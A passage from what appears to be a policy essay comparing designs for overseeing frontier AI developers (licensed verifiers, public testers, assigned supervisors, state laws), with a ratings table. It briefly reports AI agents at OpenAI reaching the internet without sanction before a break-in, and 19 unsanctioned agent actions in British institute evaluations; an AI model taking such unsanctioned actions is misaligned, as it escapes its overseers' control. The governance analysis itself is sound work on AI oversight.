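Under this design, the verifier sends a written warning to whoever can act on it, but in California there may be no one who can. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the assessment, and a verifier can't order changes or stop a release. The federal bill would solve the first problem by making assessment compulsory. Even then, a verifier visiting OpenAI in April 2026 would have missed the agents' first access to the internet in May, and the next visit would have come after the break-in.

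Kalkar and colleagues therefore want verification to continue after deployment, drawing on reports of incidents and real-world use. Verifiers would still miss problems inside a company before release unless they had access to its internal logs. A pooled fund could reduce developers' influence over verifiers. Competition among verifiers could encourage better methods, but also more lenient ones if developers chose their own verifiers.

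Polling shows public support for verification organisations but provides little evidence about whether the design works. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, published a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of these organisations. In another survey, respondents rated a mixture of verifiers and other mechanisms at least as highly as verifiers alone for catching real harms. Fathom itself argues in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private oversight isn't enough, because private bodies can supply technical knowledge but only governments can give the public a say in which risks to accept.

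### A public tester and a separate enforcer

Governments can also employ the testers themselves and leave enforcement to another agency. Public testers have some advantages that are hard to buy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and chemical weapons, and secure computing facilities. Companies may also be more willing to talk to a tester that can't punish them. And after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may be able to give the leaders of a purely investigative body stronger protection against removal than those of an enforcement agency.

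The design depends on the second agency, but most countries have built only the first. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they found had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

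Many of these governments look better equipped on paper. Eleven of the 20 had at least one provision in each of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only five had more than one in every area. Prohibitions targeted uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so officials would usually have to wait for somebody to misuse a system before they could act. The study counts provisions as they stood on 30 July 2026 and doesn't measure how well anyone enforces them.

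A public tester can witness a problem itself. Schwab and colleagues cite the British institute's record of 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its own evaluation runs. The institute could describe these actions to the developer, to ministers and to the public. A regulator could act on the finding only if it had the legal power to do so and a reason to trust somebody else's tests. Had the institute seen OpenAI's agents in May, it could have telephoned the company, which might have been enough, but it couldn't have forced the company to act.

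American transport safety has a partial solution to this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can't ground an aircraft or write a rule. When it makes a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. An AI institute could have the same right to an answer from a regulator. Ninety days would be too long for an urgent finding, since a capability that doubles every 4.3 months grows by about 60% in that time. A limit of a few days would be better for urgent findings, with 90 days for general recommendations.

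Some sceptics think countries without a frontier developer should put their effort elsewhere. Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, reaches a similar conclusion for these countries and recommends governing how people deploy AI. This is a good argument against expecting a British or Brazilian regulator to control training in California, but a much weaker one against a public tester, because a government that wants to keep dangerous models out of its hospitals has to know which models are dangerous.

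### Ratings and combinations

The ratings below are rough judgements of each design in the form its supporters or legislators have given it, assuming adequate funding. Good leadership could change several of the ratings.

| Design | Expertise | Independence from companies | Independence from government | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Strong: companies know their own systems | Weak: companies control the terms | Medium: companies run the checks, but rely on official goodwill | Weak: no penalties | Weak: a company can sit on a warning |
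| Assigned supervisors | Strong: teams study one company for years | Medium: public pay, but close daily contact | Weak: political leaders can direct officials' discretion | Strong: can delay or change a release | Strong: can see internal problems and act at once |
| State disclosure laws | Weak: states depend on companies' reports | Medium: public enforcers, but companies write their own frameworks | Strong: separately elected attorneys general in three states | Weak: small fines and no power to halt a model | Medium: short deadlines, but only for serious incidents |
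| Self-regulatory body | Strong: industry money can match industry pay | Weak: a few members fund it | Medium: private staff under a public overseer | Medium: voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Medium: quarterly updates, but reviews wait for a release |
| Licensed verifiers | Medium: specialist firms, but very few | Medium: depends on who chooses and pays them | Medium: several private bodies, but government grants the licences | Weak: can only report findings | Weak: months between assessments |
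| Public tester, separate enforcer | Medium: secret intelligence, but lower pay | Medium: no fees, but often no right of access | Medium: ministers control it unless the law protects publication | Medium: as strong as the enforcer, if one exists | Medium: can test early, but must hand over the case |

No design is strong on more than three of the five requirements, and all but the public tester are weak on at least one. The public tester avoids a "weak" rating only because the table assumes an enforcer that most countries haven't created.

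Combining designs can help, but an extra institution also means an extra handover. Suppose one regulator notices 60% of serious problems and acts on 90% of those, so it deals with 54% overall. Suppose instead that two evaluators each notice 60%, and a separate enforcer acts on 80% of what they report. If the evaluators miss problems independently, together they notice 84%, and the enforcer deals with about 67% of all serious problems. If both rely on the same company summary and miss the same problems, the enforcer deals with only 48%, less than the single regulator.

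Supervisors and a public tester would work well together for this reason. The supervisors would know a company's people and records, while the tester would examine its models without relying on the supervisors' impressions. If the law let the tester publish its findings, it would be harder for a president, or for supervisors who had grown too close to a company, to ignore them. The supervisors could get the tester access and act on what it found.

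A self-regulatory body mainly needs help staying independent of its members. A public tester could repeat a random share of its reviews, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, using tests that neither the body nor the developers had seen. The body would keep its well-paid specialists, and would know that the tester might catch a lenient report. Public money would also have to fund the definition of "safe", as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose, because even honest testing is inadequate if the standard is weak.

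The state laws and the licensed verifiers could fill each other's gaps. Illinois will require audits from 2028, the year by which California's verifiers must have their designation. If Illinois accepted that designation, its auditors would have to show expertise and independence, and California's verifiers would have customers who couldn't refuse to be audited. The states would still need a pooled fund or some other way to stop developers choosing lenient auditors, and a duty to report near misses so that auditors knew what to investigate between visits. This combination would give the states the expertise they lack, but not the power to stop a release.

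Adding licensed verifiers to voluntary commitments would help much less. Companies would get better advice and the public might learn more, but nobody would gain the power to act when a company disagreed. Britain has a similar problem, because its institute is capable of testing but no regulator can enforce changes based on the results. Giving the institute a legal right of access would not solve this unless a regulator could act on what it found.
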